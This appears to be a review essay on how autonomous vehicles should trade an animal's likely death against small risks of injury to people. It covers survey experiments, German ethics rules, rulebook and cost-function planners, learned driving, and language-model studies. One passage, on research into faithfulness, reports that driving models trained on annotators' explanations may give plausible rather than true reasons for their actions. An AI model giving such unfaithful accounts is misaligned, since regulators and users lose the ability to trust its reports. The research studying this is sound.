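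### Headsets, screens and text

An experiment with arrow keys and no brakes differs from real driving, so its method may affect people's answers. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments to test how much. In the first, 85 people chose between single obstacles, including a dog, a goat, a boar and people of different ages. Half wore headsets and had about four seconds to choose, while the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone saw some choices as realistic scenes and others as plain text. In the second experiment, 93 people wore headsets and chose only between people, sometimes with only 1.2 seconds to choose.

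The method made little difference. Participants saved children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%, whether they saw a street or read a description. In the second experiment, they valued elderly people somewhat more in the realistic scenes, and severe time pressure weakened the preference for the young. These results are reassuring for anyone who relies on cheap online surveys, but most participants were students, and the analysis focuses on the victims' age and sex. The study is weaker evidence about choices between a person and an animal, which the second experiment left out.

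Whether people act in virtual reality or read a description matters much more in some other dilemmas. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviewed 29 papers, including several on the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a man in front of it, killing him. In one experiment, 70% pushed him in virtual reality, but only 20% of those who read a description judged it acceptable. Sütfeld and colleagues had seen this gap in earlier work and suggested that traffic choices might differ because traffic experiments usually ask people to compare victims, while the footbridge dilemma makes moral principles conflict.

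Their explanation is plausible, but it would make questionnaires a less reliable way to study the choice between the dog and the 5% risk. That choice involves a clash of principles, because some people think it wrong to endanger a person at all for an animal, and those people might answer differently if they could see the dog.

Decisions made very quickly may also reveal more about people's reactions than about their values. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a driving experiment in which 32 people had two seconds to decide. Of those who had to hit either one pedestrian or five, 43% spared the five. The others could avoid hitting anyone, but only 62.5% did, though the rest are unlikely to have wanted to run five people over.

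### Pets, criminals and tourists

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors unavoidable accidents and asked which of two outcomes a self-driving car should choose. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) reports that the site collected almost 40 million judgments from 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 accidents, and the visitor always knew for certain who would die. Visitors worldwide strongly preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. The preference for people over animals was weaker in a cluster of mainly Central and South American countries and French overseas territories.

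*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, compares its survey results with the German rules. The public clearly agrees with Rule 7 that people come before animals, but its strong preference for the young conflicts with Rule 9, which forbids distinctions by age. The security company Sophos highlighted this conflict in its report on the survey, along with the researchers' warning that the German guidelines may not transfer easily to other cultures.

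Visitors' agreement with Rule 7 covers only part of the rule. They compared a person's death with a pet's death, and hardly anyone disputes that humans come first in that case. They were not asked whether a pet should die to save a person from a bruise, or from a small chance of one. Even when the choice was between deaths, the preference for humans had exceptions. When the researchers ranked individual characters by how often visitors spared them, the dog came slightly above the criminal, and only the cat came below both. Programming a car to follow that ranking would break both Rule 7 and Rule 9.

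People also make exceptions for their own animals. In *Choosing Between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal* (2013), Topolski, Weaver and colleagues asked 573 people to imagine a runaway bus heading for a person and a pet, only one of whom they could save. When the pet was their own and the person was a foreign tourist, about 40% chose the pet. The share was lower when the person was closer to the participant, and hardly anyone chose the pet over a sibling. Participants were much less willing to save a pet that belonged to someone else.

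When animals belong to strangers, most adults rank humans very far above them. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) asked children aged five to nine and adults whom to save when varying numbers of people and animals were in danger. Children often saved several dogs before one person, but almost all the adults saved one person before 100 dogs. The adults' answers fit strict priority for humans, but they fit two other views equally well: that one human death is as bad as the deaths of 500 dogs, and that the deaths of any number of dogs add up to less than one human death. These views have very different implications for a car that can save a dog at a tiny risk to a person, and asking people about ever larger numbers of dogs would never fully distinguish between them.

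*Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2021), by Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, takes its title from an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in the 1970s: we may add up and trade off harms to animals, but people have rights that we may not violate even to produce a better total. In ten studies with 4,662 participants, people thought it more acceptable to harm a few animals to save more animals than to harm a few humans to save more humans. The difference was one of degree, with participants most reluctant to harm humans for the greater good, then dogs, then chimpanzees and then pigs.

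This suggests that most people don't divide beings into those with absolute protection and those with none, as one might expect from a strict ranking. The studies still can't show how much weight people give an animal relative to a human, because each trade they compared was within a single species. Someone might sacrifice one pig to save five and yet refuse to expose a person to any danger for a pig's sake.

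### When the odds vary

In three studies with 1,011 Americans, Krügel and his colleague Matthias Uhl tested whether risk changes people's moral judgments. They began with the standard trolley case, in which diverting the trolley kills one person and saves five. Of those who saw this case, 92% favoured diverting the trolley. When the five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way, 91% favoured it.

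In the second study, the five people had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of escaping. As that chance rose, the share of participants who would sacrifice the one person fell gradually, to 49% at an 80% chance. At that point either choice means one expected death (20% of five), so we would expect people who compare expected harm to split evenly. But the gradual decline shows that some participants stopped diverting the trolley at lower chances of escape, when diverting it would still have meant fewer expected deaths.

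The third study used a situation much closer to ordinary traffic. An empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch of road with five workers on one side and one on the other. The single worker always faced a 1% chance of an accident if the car went his way, while the chance for the group was 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%. The answers were almost the same as in the second study. Krügel concludes that risk changes moral judgments steadily. Some critics of trolley studies had expected risk to make people think about the problem in a completely different way, but Krügel concludes that it doesn't.

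The result matters for animals because it counts against the idea that people ignore risks of around 1%. They evidently compared 0.2% with 1% much as they had compared 20% with certainty. But that comparison was between humans, and both risks shrank by the same factor. In the dog case, the animal's death stays almost certain while the person's risk becomes very small. People who compare risks sensibly between humans may still refuse to do so between a human and a dog.

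*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* criticises earlier research for concentrating on certain death, and looks for the point at which people change their minds. Pucci and Gagliardi summarise its four experiments, which had 681 participants in total. Participants programmed a car either to swerve into a wall, endangering the driver, or to carry on towards five pedestrians. They protected the pedestrians more often when the driver's risk of injury was low or the pedestrians' risk was high, and their choices switched at fairly regular combinations of the two risks. In the last experiment, they were also more willing to put the driver at risk after learning that others had done so.

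People consider more than the harms, however. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, ran two experiments with 1,638 participants. A self-driving car had to either brake in its lane or swerve, and both options could lead to a collision with another road user. In the first experiment, when participants knew the probabilities of a collision, their judgments depended on them. But many regarded braking in lane as a reasonable default even when swerving had the lower expected harm. In the second, learning that somebody had been hit affected participants' opinion of the car less if it had stayed in its lane than if it had swerved.

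If people prefer a default in this way, an exchange rate alone won't describe their judgments about animals. They might accept a 0.1% risk to a person from braking for a dog, but reject the same risk from steering towards a cyclist. A model based only on outcomes would not capture this difference. There may be good reasons for it, since other people can predict braking, and a swerve shifts danger onto someone who was safe before.

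Krügel and Uhl's latest experiment dealt with risks too small to count as emergencies. They showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move it sideways in 99 steps. A collision was least likely when the car drove exactly in the middle, but participants moved it away from whichever vehicle carried more people and gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant. They accepted a somewhat higher chance of a crash in return for a less serious one, even when they had to imagine sitting in the self-driving car and bearing the extra risk themselves.

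That willingness is surprising, because earlier surveys had found that people would rather not buy a car that might sacrifice its passengers. But risk is easier to accept when it is imagined, and nobody in the study could get hurt. It is also unknown whether passengers who would accept a little danger to protect a family in the next lane would do the same for an animal such as a fox.

No published experiment seems to have tested how people choose between an animal's nearly certain death and a small risk to a person. None of the driving studies that Pucci and Gagliardi describe did so, and their table lists animals among the obstacles in only one, the 2017 experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues. Carlson and colleagues varied a dog's chance of dying in their survey of dog owners, but they asked the owners to weigh it against money.

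The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe a dog that will die unless the car brakes hard, vary the risk of injury to the driver behind from 5% down to one in a million, and find the level at which half the participants would brake. If that level were 0.1%, the typical participant would be weighing one injury the same as about 1,000 dogs' deaths. The researchers would also have to specify how bad the injury was and ask about braking and swerving separately.

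### Why the fitted values can't simply be multiplied by probabilities

The value-of-life model's existing numbers can't replace that experiment, because they are the wrong kind for calculating expected harm. Such a calculation would, for example, multiply the model's number for a person by 0.05 and compare the result with its number for a dog.

The model uses only the difference between two values, so adding the same amount to every value leaves its predictions unchanged. Suppose a person has a value of 5 and a dog 2. A 5% risk to the person then comes to 0.25, which is less than 2, so the car should save the dog. Subtracting 1.9 from both values gives the person 3.1 and the dog 0.1, and the model predicts the same choices as before. But the 5% risk now comes to 0.155, which is more than 0.1, so the same experimental results would support letting the dog die.

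A designer could fix the zero point by giving an empty lane the value zero, since driving into it harms nobody, but the results would still be absurd. Suppose participants choose an empty lane over hitting a dog in 97% of trials, and choose hitting a dog over hitting a person in 97% of trials. The model's formula converts each preference into a difference of about 3.5, so the dog is worth 3.5 and the person 7. One person would then count as much as two dogs, and a car that multiplied these values by probabilities would accept almost a 50% chance of killing a person to save a dog.

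Perhaps nobody in that experiment holds such a view. They might all think a person is worth ten thousand dogs, and the 3% of odd choices might be mistakes. The model's values measure how reliably people choose one thing over another, not how much more they care about it. Nearly everyone would take £20 over £10, and just as many would take £1,000 over £10, but the second choice matters much more. In the 2017 experiment, the values covered only half as wide a range when participants had one second to choose as when they had four, although the shorter time limit surely didn't halve how much they cared about the difference between a child and an object.

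Participants may also not have believed that the "certain" outcomes were certain. In a study of trolley-like dilemmas, *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, participants read that particular outcomes "will" happen, but mostly rated them as less than 100% likely. Their estimates varied between dilemmas and were related to their choices. A participant in a driving experiment might likewise steer towards a man and away from a dog because he expects the man to jump clear. The fitted values would then already include unrecorded guesses about probability, and multiplying them by a probability would count part of the risk twice.

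Even if we knew exactly how much people value each possible victim, we wouldn't know whether they want a car to multiply those values by the probability of harm. The trolley studies suggest that they roughly do when all the victims are human, but the preference for braking in lane suggests that they sometimes don't. Experiments could test this by varying the odds and fitting the model to the results. Sütfeld and colleagues point out that their kind of model can include probabilities of injury as additional factors. It would then estimate how much risk people accept to spare an animal, without assuming that a 5% risk of injury matters a twentieth as much as certain injury.

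### From what people choose to what a car should do

If researchers ran the missing experiment and found that most people accept a 0.1% risk of injury to save a dog, that would not by itself show that cars should accept it too. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that cars on public roads should behave as the public would choose unless there is a strong reason against it. Krügel defends a premise of this kind, arguing that citizens should have a say in how much risk it is acceptable to impose on them because they are the people on the road. He adds that engineers can estimate how dangerous a manoeuvre is, but that this gives them no special competence to decide whether the danger is acceptable.

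Krügel reports that the philosopher Sven Nyholm objects to relying on people's choices, because he thinks ethics has to weigh the reasons for each option and not just count who prefers it. Others warn that preferences can be bad, for example racist. These are serious objections to treating survey results as the final word, but they have less force against using the results as evidence. Moral philosophers also rely on judgments about particular cases, often only their own, and the argument against strict priority depends on one such judgment about braking for a dog.

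Keeling raised a different objection to the 2017 experiment, which Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) report in *Response*. He argued that their approach commits them to letting snap judgments determine what is right, although people think badly under the pressure of a collision. They replied that participants with four seconds to decide chose very consistently, which doesn't suggest that their thinking broke down. But consistency is poor evidence of good thinking, since people may make the same choices because they share a prejudice.

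Their better reply is that they never proposed copying human behaviour unaltered. On this view, experiments provide starting values for someone else to correct. An engineer can read the values in a simple model, remove a factor such as age, and impose rules on the rest. Sütfeld and colleagues also think such data are useful where moral theories disagree or have neglected something, and give the value of animals as an example.

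People's preferences may need a lot of correcting, as their bias towards pets shows. Participants in these studies favour dogs over pigs, and many favour their own dog over a foreign tourist. The preference for one's own dog clearly can't guide a car, because the tourist has to share the road with that car and may have a dog at home that he would save before any of the participants. A regulator could reasonably exclude that preference for the same reason that Rule 9 excludes preferences for particular kinds of people.

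It is harder to decide whether to remove the general preference for dogs. A dog's death usually causes its owner grief, and a regulator may count that harm as well as the dog's own. Sütfeld and colleagues think the public might accept a system that favours pets over game or birds. But the owner's grief justifies only adding to the dog's value. It is no reason to think that a pig or a deer suffers less when a car hits it. A model fitted to people's choices can't show how much of the preference comes from concern for owners and how much from indifference to pigs.

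The same difficulty affects the priority of humans. Caviola and colleagues found that people were more willing to harm animals than humans even when the animals could supposedly think and suffer more than the humans. Part of the preference therefore rested on species alone. Critics of Rule 7 call this speciesism, and a defender of the rule can't answer them by pointing out that most people share the preference. The finding doesn't show that the preference is wrong either, since Bernard Williams and others have defended loyalty to one's own species as legitimate.

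Inconsistent answers are a more practical problem. Ordinary mistakes made under time pressure tend to cancel out in a large sample, so they needn't worry a regulator much. But some inconsistencies shift nearly everyone's answers in the same direction. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that dilemmas about sacrificing people are especially sensitive to wording, and participants in the studies of injury risk changed their answers when they heard what others had chosen. People also approve of cars that would sacrifice a passenger for several pedestrians, but say they would rather not buy one. When answers conflict like this, someone has to decide which one reflects the person's real view, and more data of the same kind won't settle it.

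It would be sensible to give more weight to answers that people keep after the question is reworded and they have seen the totals. Someone who would brake for a dog at a 0.1% risk could be told that this means one injury in a thousand encounters, and could then reconsider. If people kept their answer, whatever it was, it would be better evidence than before. This would take longer than asking them to judge 13 accidents on a website, and would probably mean smaller samples.

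Neither the 2017 experiment nor the Moral Machine used a representative sample. Students and philosophers dominated the first, and the forty million judgments in the second came from volunteers who could take part repeatedly. The broad preference for humans is so common that a better sample is unlikely to reverse it, but a figure such as 0.1% is more sensitive to who takes part. Dog owners, cyclists and people who have hit a deer might give quite different answers, so the average could depend heavily on how many of each were included. Researchers can recruit a balanced sample for questions about risk, as Krügel and Uhl did for their German survey.

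Surveys can't include the animals. Krügel argues that the public should be asked because the people who bear the risks should have a say in them, but in these choices a dog or a deer bears the largest risk. Adults are better placed to judge on behalf of small children, who can't take part in surveys either, because they were once children, many are parents, and they are expected to put a child's safety before their own. People who answer questions about animals on the road are judging a conflict between the animals' safety and their own.

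People's choices are therefore a better guide to what is right on some questions than on others. If a representative group of passengers say, after seeing the figures, that they would accept a one-in-a-million risk of injury to save a dog, they are deciding about a danger to themselves, and a regulator would need a good reason to overrule them. Cyclists and drivers behind the car could answer the same question about the risks they face, and might well set a lower limit. But the public's opinion about how much the dog's life is worth has no more authority than the reasons behind it.

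## Writing the priority into software: ranked rules, cost functions and learned driving

Even if a regulator decides how much risk to a person a dog's life can justify, engineers still have to build that decision into the car. They can rank rules, put weights into a cost function, or train a model on examples of driving and accept whatever balance between people and animals it learns. "People before animals" can lead to different manoeuvres depending on which method they use. In the example used so far, gentle braking has a 95% chance of killing the dog and a 0.01% chance of injuring a person. Hard braking changes those figures to 30% and 0.1%, and swerving makes both 5%.

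### Driving laws in order of importance

Discussions of machine ethics often start with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, notes that a car obeying this law literally could not brake suddenly even to avoid a crash, because the stop might give its passengers whiplash. It might not drive at all, since driving in traffic always carries some risk.

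The ordered laws of Gerdes and Thornton avoid this problem by ranking collisions instead of harms:

1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless it would have to break the first law to avoid doing so.
3. It should not hit anything else, unless it would have to break one of the first two.

A dog falls under "anything else", along with walls and rubbish bins. The software only has to identify an obstacle's broad category, without estimating how badly anyone would get hurt, so cars could follow these laws with fairly simple sensors. But the order leaves out the German commission's middle step, which puts sparing a highly developed animal before preventing simple damage to property. If a car had to hit either a dog or a bin, the laws would not favour hitting the bin.

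Software can enforce such laws as constraints, conditions that every path must meet. If no path meets them all, the software turns them into very large penalties, with the largest for hitting pedestrians and cyclists, and picks the path with the lowest total penalty. So when the laws conflict, the ranking is no longer absolute and depends on weights that an engineer had to choose.

What happens to the dog depends largely on which possible collisions the laws cover. If they cover only those that the software rates as likely, it ignores the 0.1% chance of being hit from behind. Hard braking then satisfies all three laws, whereas gentle braking breaks the third, so the car brakes hard. This is better for the dog than strict priority, but the same reasoning permits a swerve that should narrowly miss the cyclist but has a 5% chance of hitting them. Only some further preference, such as keeping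 to the lane, would prevent it. If engineers instead applied the laws to every possible collision, however improbable, the first two laws would nearly always determine what the car does, and the danger to the dog would almost never affect the decision.

Gerdes has since worked with Ford on drawing priorities from a different source. In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an interview published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, he argues that drivers already have a social contract with each other, set out in traffic law and courts' interpretation of it. Under this approach, whether a car should brake for a dog depends partly on what courts expect of human drivers in the same situation.

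### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a more flexible ranking in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They used it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by the parts supplier Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a formula that scores a possible outcome, meaning the movements of everyone in the scene. A score of zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations.

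The order of the rules then gives an order of outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. Suppose a rule against hurting animals ranks above one against damaging property. Scraping a parked car to avoid hitting a dog violates the property rule more than hitting the dog would, but violates the animal rule less, so it is the better outcome.

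Some pairs of rules can be left unranked. If nobody has decided whether sparing an animal comes before staying in lane, a path that crosses the line to save a dog is neither better nor worse than one that stays in lane and kills it. Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a national authority can fix the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers, who must resolve them before the car can plan. The drawback for animals is that the manufacturer decides their priority if the authority doesn't. Censi and colleagues also prove that the order of outcomes can't be circular, as it was when a threshold made light, medium and full braking each lose to another.

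When the researchers wrote, nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups, including rules for rare cases such as "do not scare farm animals". The researchers put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion, so animals could rank above property, as the German commission wants, or below passengers' comfort.

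Adding animals to a rulebook later would be hard. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is generally guaranteed to preserve the existing ranking of outcomes only if it goes at the very bottom. If an authority approved a rulebook without animals and a manufacturer later added them at the bottom, a dog's life would matter only in choosing between paths that were equally quick and comfortable. Anyone who wants animals to count for more has to include them from the start or revise the approved ranking.

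Graded scores are useful when a car can't avoid breaking a rule. A speed-limit rule can measure how long the car exceeds the limit, and a rule against harming people can measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. The same could work for animals. A rule that measured energy would count hitting a dog at 20 km/h as about a sixth as bad as hitting it at 50 km/h. If the rule only recorded whether the car hit the dog, both impacts would score the same, and slowing down would not improve the score once a collision was certain.

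Rulebooks score outcomes, however, and the planner has to choose among risks. Someone must decide how to score a manoeuvre that will probably hurt nobody but might. With the same ranking throughout (people, then the dog, then staying in lane), the choice changes with the score for human safety:

| What the human-safety rule measures | Gentle braking | Hard braking | Swerving | Manoeuvre chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
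| Injuries in the most likely outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hard braking |
| Chance of an injury | 0.01% | 0.1% | 5% | Gentle braking |
| Chance of an injury in excess of 0.15% | 0 | 0 | 4.85% | Hard braking |

In the top row, all three manoeuvres tie on human safety. If the animal rule also uses the most likely outcome, hard braking and swerving both spare the dog, so the choice between them depends on the lane rule. The middle row applies strict priority. The bottom row applies a risk cap, written as a rule that counts only the risk above a limit. Censi and colleagues score clearance from obstacles similarly, counting only the distance by which the car comes too close.

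A rulebook can also merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which lets it combine a cap on risk to people with an exchange rate between dogs and injuries. The top rule would count only risk to people above 0.15%. Below it, a merged rule would add the dog's chance of dying to the chance of an injury multiplied by, say, 100. The top rule rules out swerving, and the merged rule gives 0.96 for gentle braking and 0.40 for hard braking, so the car brakes hard. If an injury counted as much as only three dogs, the merged rule alone would make the car swerve, but the top rule would still prevent it. A rulebook therefore doesn't require strict priority, although its ranked format makes strict priority the easiest thing to write.

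The order can also determine who gets hurt. In one planning experiment, the researchers made nuTonomy's software register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop from 34 km/h. When all collisions counted alike, the car planned to swerve into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to slow down before hitting the vehicle there. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority, it planned to stay in its lane and hit a vehicle that was driving against the traffic. A ranking by fault would be dangerous if sparing animals came below avoiding collisions caused by the car but above avoiding collisions caused by others. The driver behind is usually to blame for a rear-end crash, so the car would brake as hard as possible for a dog however close that driver was.

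### A planner that adds up risks

A cost function adds up weighted penalties instead of ranking rules. Engineers could imitate a ranking by giving a person's injury a billion times the weight of a dog's death, but weights that far apart can make the calculation unstable and the car's steering and braking erratic. They therefore often keep a few requirements as hard limits and weigh the rest against each other.

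The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues does this for danger to people. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision, p, by the estimated harm, H. The estimate starts from the change of speed that a collision would cause. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, whose paths meet at an angle α, the change for A is:

Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

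A formula fitted to American crash records converts this change and the part of the vehicle that is hit into a number between 0 and 1, based on the probability of a serious injury. It has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for those without such protection. The risk to a road user from a whole path is the highest value of p × H along it.

Five principles then determine how the planner treats these risks:

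- It prefers paths with a low average risk across all road users.
- It prefers paths that spread the risk equally.
- It tries to reduce the worst harm that could befall anyone, however improbable that harm is.
- It gives less weight to risks borne by the people responsible for them.
- It rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk if any other path is available.

The planner treats the last of these as a limit and combines the other four in a weighted sum. If an acceptable path exists, it also adds penalties for delay and discomfort to the sum.

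None of the formulas includes an animal's interests, because the harm scale covers only injury to people. If the software leaves the dog off its list of obstacles, hitting it adds no penalty. Braking does add a penalty, for lost time and comfort and a slightly higher risk of being hit from behind, so the path with the lowest total penalty may go straight over the dog at full speed. If the software treats the dog as an obstacle, it searches for a path that avoids a collision within the risk limit, but if there is no such path, the dog no longer affects its choice.

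A large animal would fare somewhat better because it endangers the passengers. According to the formula for Δv, a 1,500 kg car that hits a stationary 30 kg dog at 50 km/h slows by about 1 km/h, which hurts nobody inside. Hitting a 600 kg cow slows it by about 14 km/h. The formula probably understates the danger from the cow, because it was designed for collisions between road users and a tall animal may come through the windscreen.

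Simply adding the dog to the list of road users would make things worse. The planner would then value a dog's life as highly as a person's, and its equality principle would favour giving them equal risks. With gentle braking, the dog faces a 95% risk and the person a 0.01% risk. With a swerve, both face 5%. The equality principle would therefore favour the swerve, even though it puts the person in more danger. An engineer who wanted to protect animals would have to add a separate cost for them, outside the principles of fairness between people. The ratio of that cost to the cost of risk to people would be the exchange rate.

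Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from the United States, Europe and China, some taken from recordings and others made by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that counted only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for every group compared with the standard one. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it put others at much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

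The crashes that occurred in the simulation support this less clearly. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate risk modelling and the small number of crashes. They weighted all the principles equally as an example and did not recommend a maximum risk. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. The missing reactions are a serious gap when considering animals, because the danger of braking for a dog depends mainly on how the driver behind reacts.

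### How a car can learn an exchange rate nobody chose

Developers can also use imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded driving, or reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards in simulation. Goodall's early example of imitation learning is Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer from two minutes of human driving.

A model that learns by imitating human drivers can acquire an exchange rate between animal deaths and human injuries without anyone mentioning animals. Suppose the recorded drivers usually braked hard for a dog when the car behind was 40 metres away, but rarely when it was 10 metres away. A model that copies them will switch between braking hard and not doing so at some distance in between. The risk that braking hard at that distance would injure someone implies how many dogs' deaths the model treats as equal to one injury.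 The drivers may never have thought about this trade-off, and the engineers may not know that the recordings contain any dogs.

In reinforcement learning, the designers do write numbers down, but perhaps without animals in mind. A model might lose 1,000 points for injuring a person and ten for hitting anything else. The designer was thinking of bins and bollards, but has also valued a dog's life at a hundredth of a human injury. If the training works as intended, the car brakes hard in the dog example. If the designer had chosen one point instead of ten, an injury would count as much as 1,000 dogs, and the car would brake gently. If the simulator contains no animals, the penalty is never applied to one, and the car's behaviour towards a dog depends on how much the dog resembles something encountered in training.

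Recordings of driving contain too few animals for a model to learn much about them. Goodall's figures for wildlife crashes and total mileage imply roughly one such crash for every 11.5 million miles of American driving. Cars meet animals much more often than they hit them, but a model trained to match recorded driving can match nearly all of its examples while ignoring animals. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, warn that biased data can lead driving algorithms to favour the safety of some groups of road users over others. Foxes and deer are likely to be among the most poorly represented groups in driving data.

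The danger to people is even harder to learn from recordings. If hard braking injures someone in 0.1% of cases, a developer will see on average one injury per thousand recorded hard stops, and will need many thousands of stops to distinguish this risk from 0.01%. A recording also shows only what happened after the driver's actual choice, not whether the car behind would have stopped if the driver had braked harder.

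A car that learns by copying people also copies their mistakes. Goodall points out that a driver might push another vehicle into oncoming traffic to save himself. He argues that a car should learn how people think they ought to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. Someone who swerves violently to avoid a rabbit may soon afterwards think it was a serious mistake, but the recorded driving data would not include that judgment.

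### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving systems include a language model because their developers hope its general knowledge will help with situations missing from the recordings. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys such systems. Several, including LINGO-2 from the British company Wayve, produce a description in words as well as a path. A language model is trained on a lot of text about dogs, so it might predict that a dog could be following a ball that rolls into the road, even if no recording showed this.

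The driving data can still leave animals out. For example, the labelling instructions in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) define a "yield" decision as giving way to a pedestrian, cross-traffic, a cyclist or an emergency vehicle. Slowing for a dog doesn't fit that definition, so the label may record a stop or a change of speed but not the reason for it.

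*Commit2Drive* (2026) presents a model that states its decision in a fixed form of words, such as slowing to a certain speed and following the lane, before it plans a path. Another fixed sentence reports any vulnerable road user within 30 metres. The developers worked out which decisions a situation allowed by trying an expert's path at different speeds. These trials ignore most collisions with a vehicle directly behind, because a recorded vehicle can't react when the car ahead slows more than it did in the recording. This is reasonable when working with recordings, but being hit from behind is the main danger when a car brakes for a dog.

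A driving model's explanation in words improves transparency only if it gives the real reason for what the car did. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines whether the reasoning these models give is faithful to their driving. It includes instructions for an annotator to explain a car's driving from an overhead plot, a speed chart and a camera image with the car's next six seconds of travel drawn on it. If the car slowed near both a bend and a dog, the annotator has to guess which of them mattered. A model trained on such explanations may learn to give reasons that people find plausible rather than the real ones.

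In a case study, *DriveAction* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 could do well on questions about a driving scene and still choose the wrong action. A car that correctly reports a dog in the road might therefore still fail to brake for it. In navigation tasks, however, the model chose actions well despite giving weaker answers about the scene.

### What language models choose in traffic dilemmas

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to 52 general-purpose language models, testing most of them on at least 10,000 dilemmas. Most of the models favoured humans over pets, and many did so more strongly than people do. The researchers measured how much a character's chance of being spared rose when it was a human instead of a pet. For people, the difference was 0.6, roughly equivalent to sparing the humans in 80%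 of cases and the pets in 20%. For GPT-4, it was above 0.9, or at least 95% to 5%.

Scores could differ widely between versions of the same model. An early version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.7, close to the human figure, but later updates scored only 0.2, a split of about 60% to 40%. If a car relied on such a model, a routine update might change how the car treated animals without its manufacturer noticing. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may score differently.

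Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations and found that larger ones generally came closer to people's choices. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance from those choices by about 21%. But that distance combines nine preferences, including age, sex and social status, so it doesn't show that larger models came closer on animals. Matching people's choices also isn't always better, since the public's preference for the young conflicts with Rule 9.

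In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked seven AI models which of two sinking boats to save, with one human in one boat and up to 100 dogs or pigs in the other. The models chose one human over several animals more often than people did, although they expressed slightly less speciesism when asked directly. They showed no preference for the human when the human and the animal had equal mental abilities. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models respond more to mental capacity than to species. If so, a car guided by such a model could violate Rule 9 by giving less protection to a person with a severe mental disability.

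None of these studies measured an exchange rate that a planner could use, because every outcome was certain. The models were also answering questions, not driving. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused at first to answer Moral Machine dilemmas, which a moving car can't do.

### Measuring the rate by testing

A driving model's exchange rate between human injuries and animal deaths is easier to measure from its driving than from its answers to questions. Testers could simulate a dog running into the road while another car follows at various distances, and use a separate crash model to estimate the risk of injury at each distance. They would then find the distance at which the driving model brakes hard in half the runs. If hard braking at that distance adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of an injury and lowers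 the dog's chance of dying by 65 points, the model gives one injury the same weight as 325 dog deaths.

The test would need a comparison with a cardboard box of the same size, since a car that brakes equally hard for the box isn't responding to the dog's life. Testers could also replace the dog with a fox or a pig, or put a cyclist alongside to see when the car steers. The results might not fit any single rate, because a model that learned from a few scattered examples could give a dog's life great weight on a sunny street and hardly any in rain. The model might also brake the same way wherever the car behind was, which would mean it wasn't weighing the risk of hitting the dog against the risk of being hit from behind. A regulator should know this before approving the model.

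Every new version of the software would need the same test. Carmakers already crash-test new car models, and simulating an encounter with a dog costs much less than crashing a real car into a wall.

### Rules around a learned driver

In 2014, Goodall proposed combining rules with machine learning in three phases. In the first, engineers, lawyers and ethicists would agree on public rules, such as preferring injuries to deaths and property damage to injuries. Where the rules gave no answer, the car would brake and evade. In the second, a neural network would learn from real and simulated crashes and near-crashes. People would rate actions as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash. The rules from the first phase would remain as boundaries. In the third, software would translate what the network had learned into rules that people could read. Goodall compares this approach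 to raising a child, with parents enforcing limits while the child's moral judgement develops.

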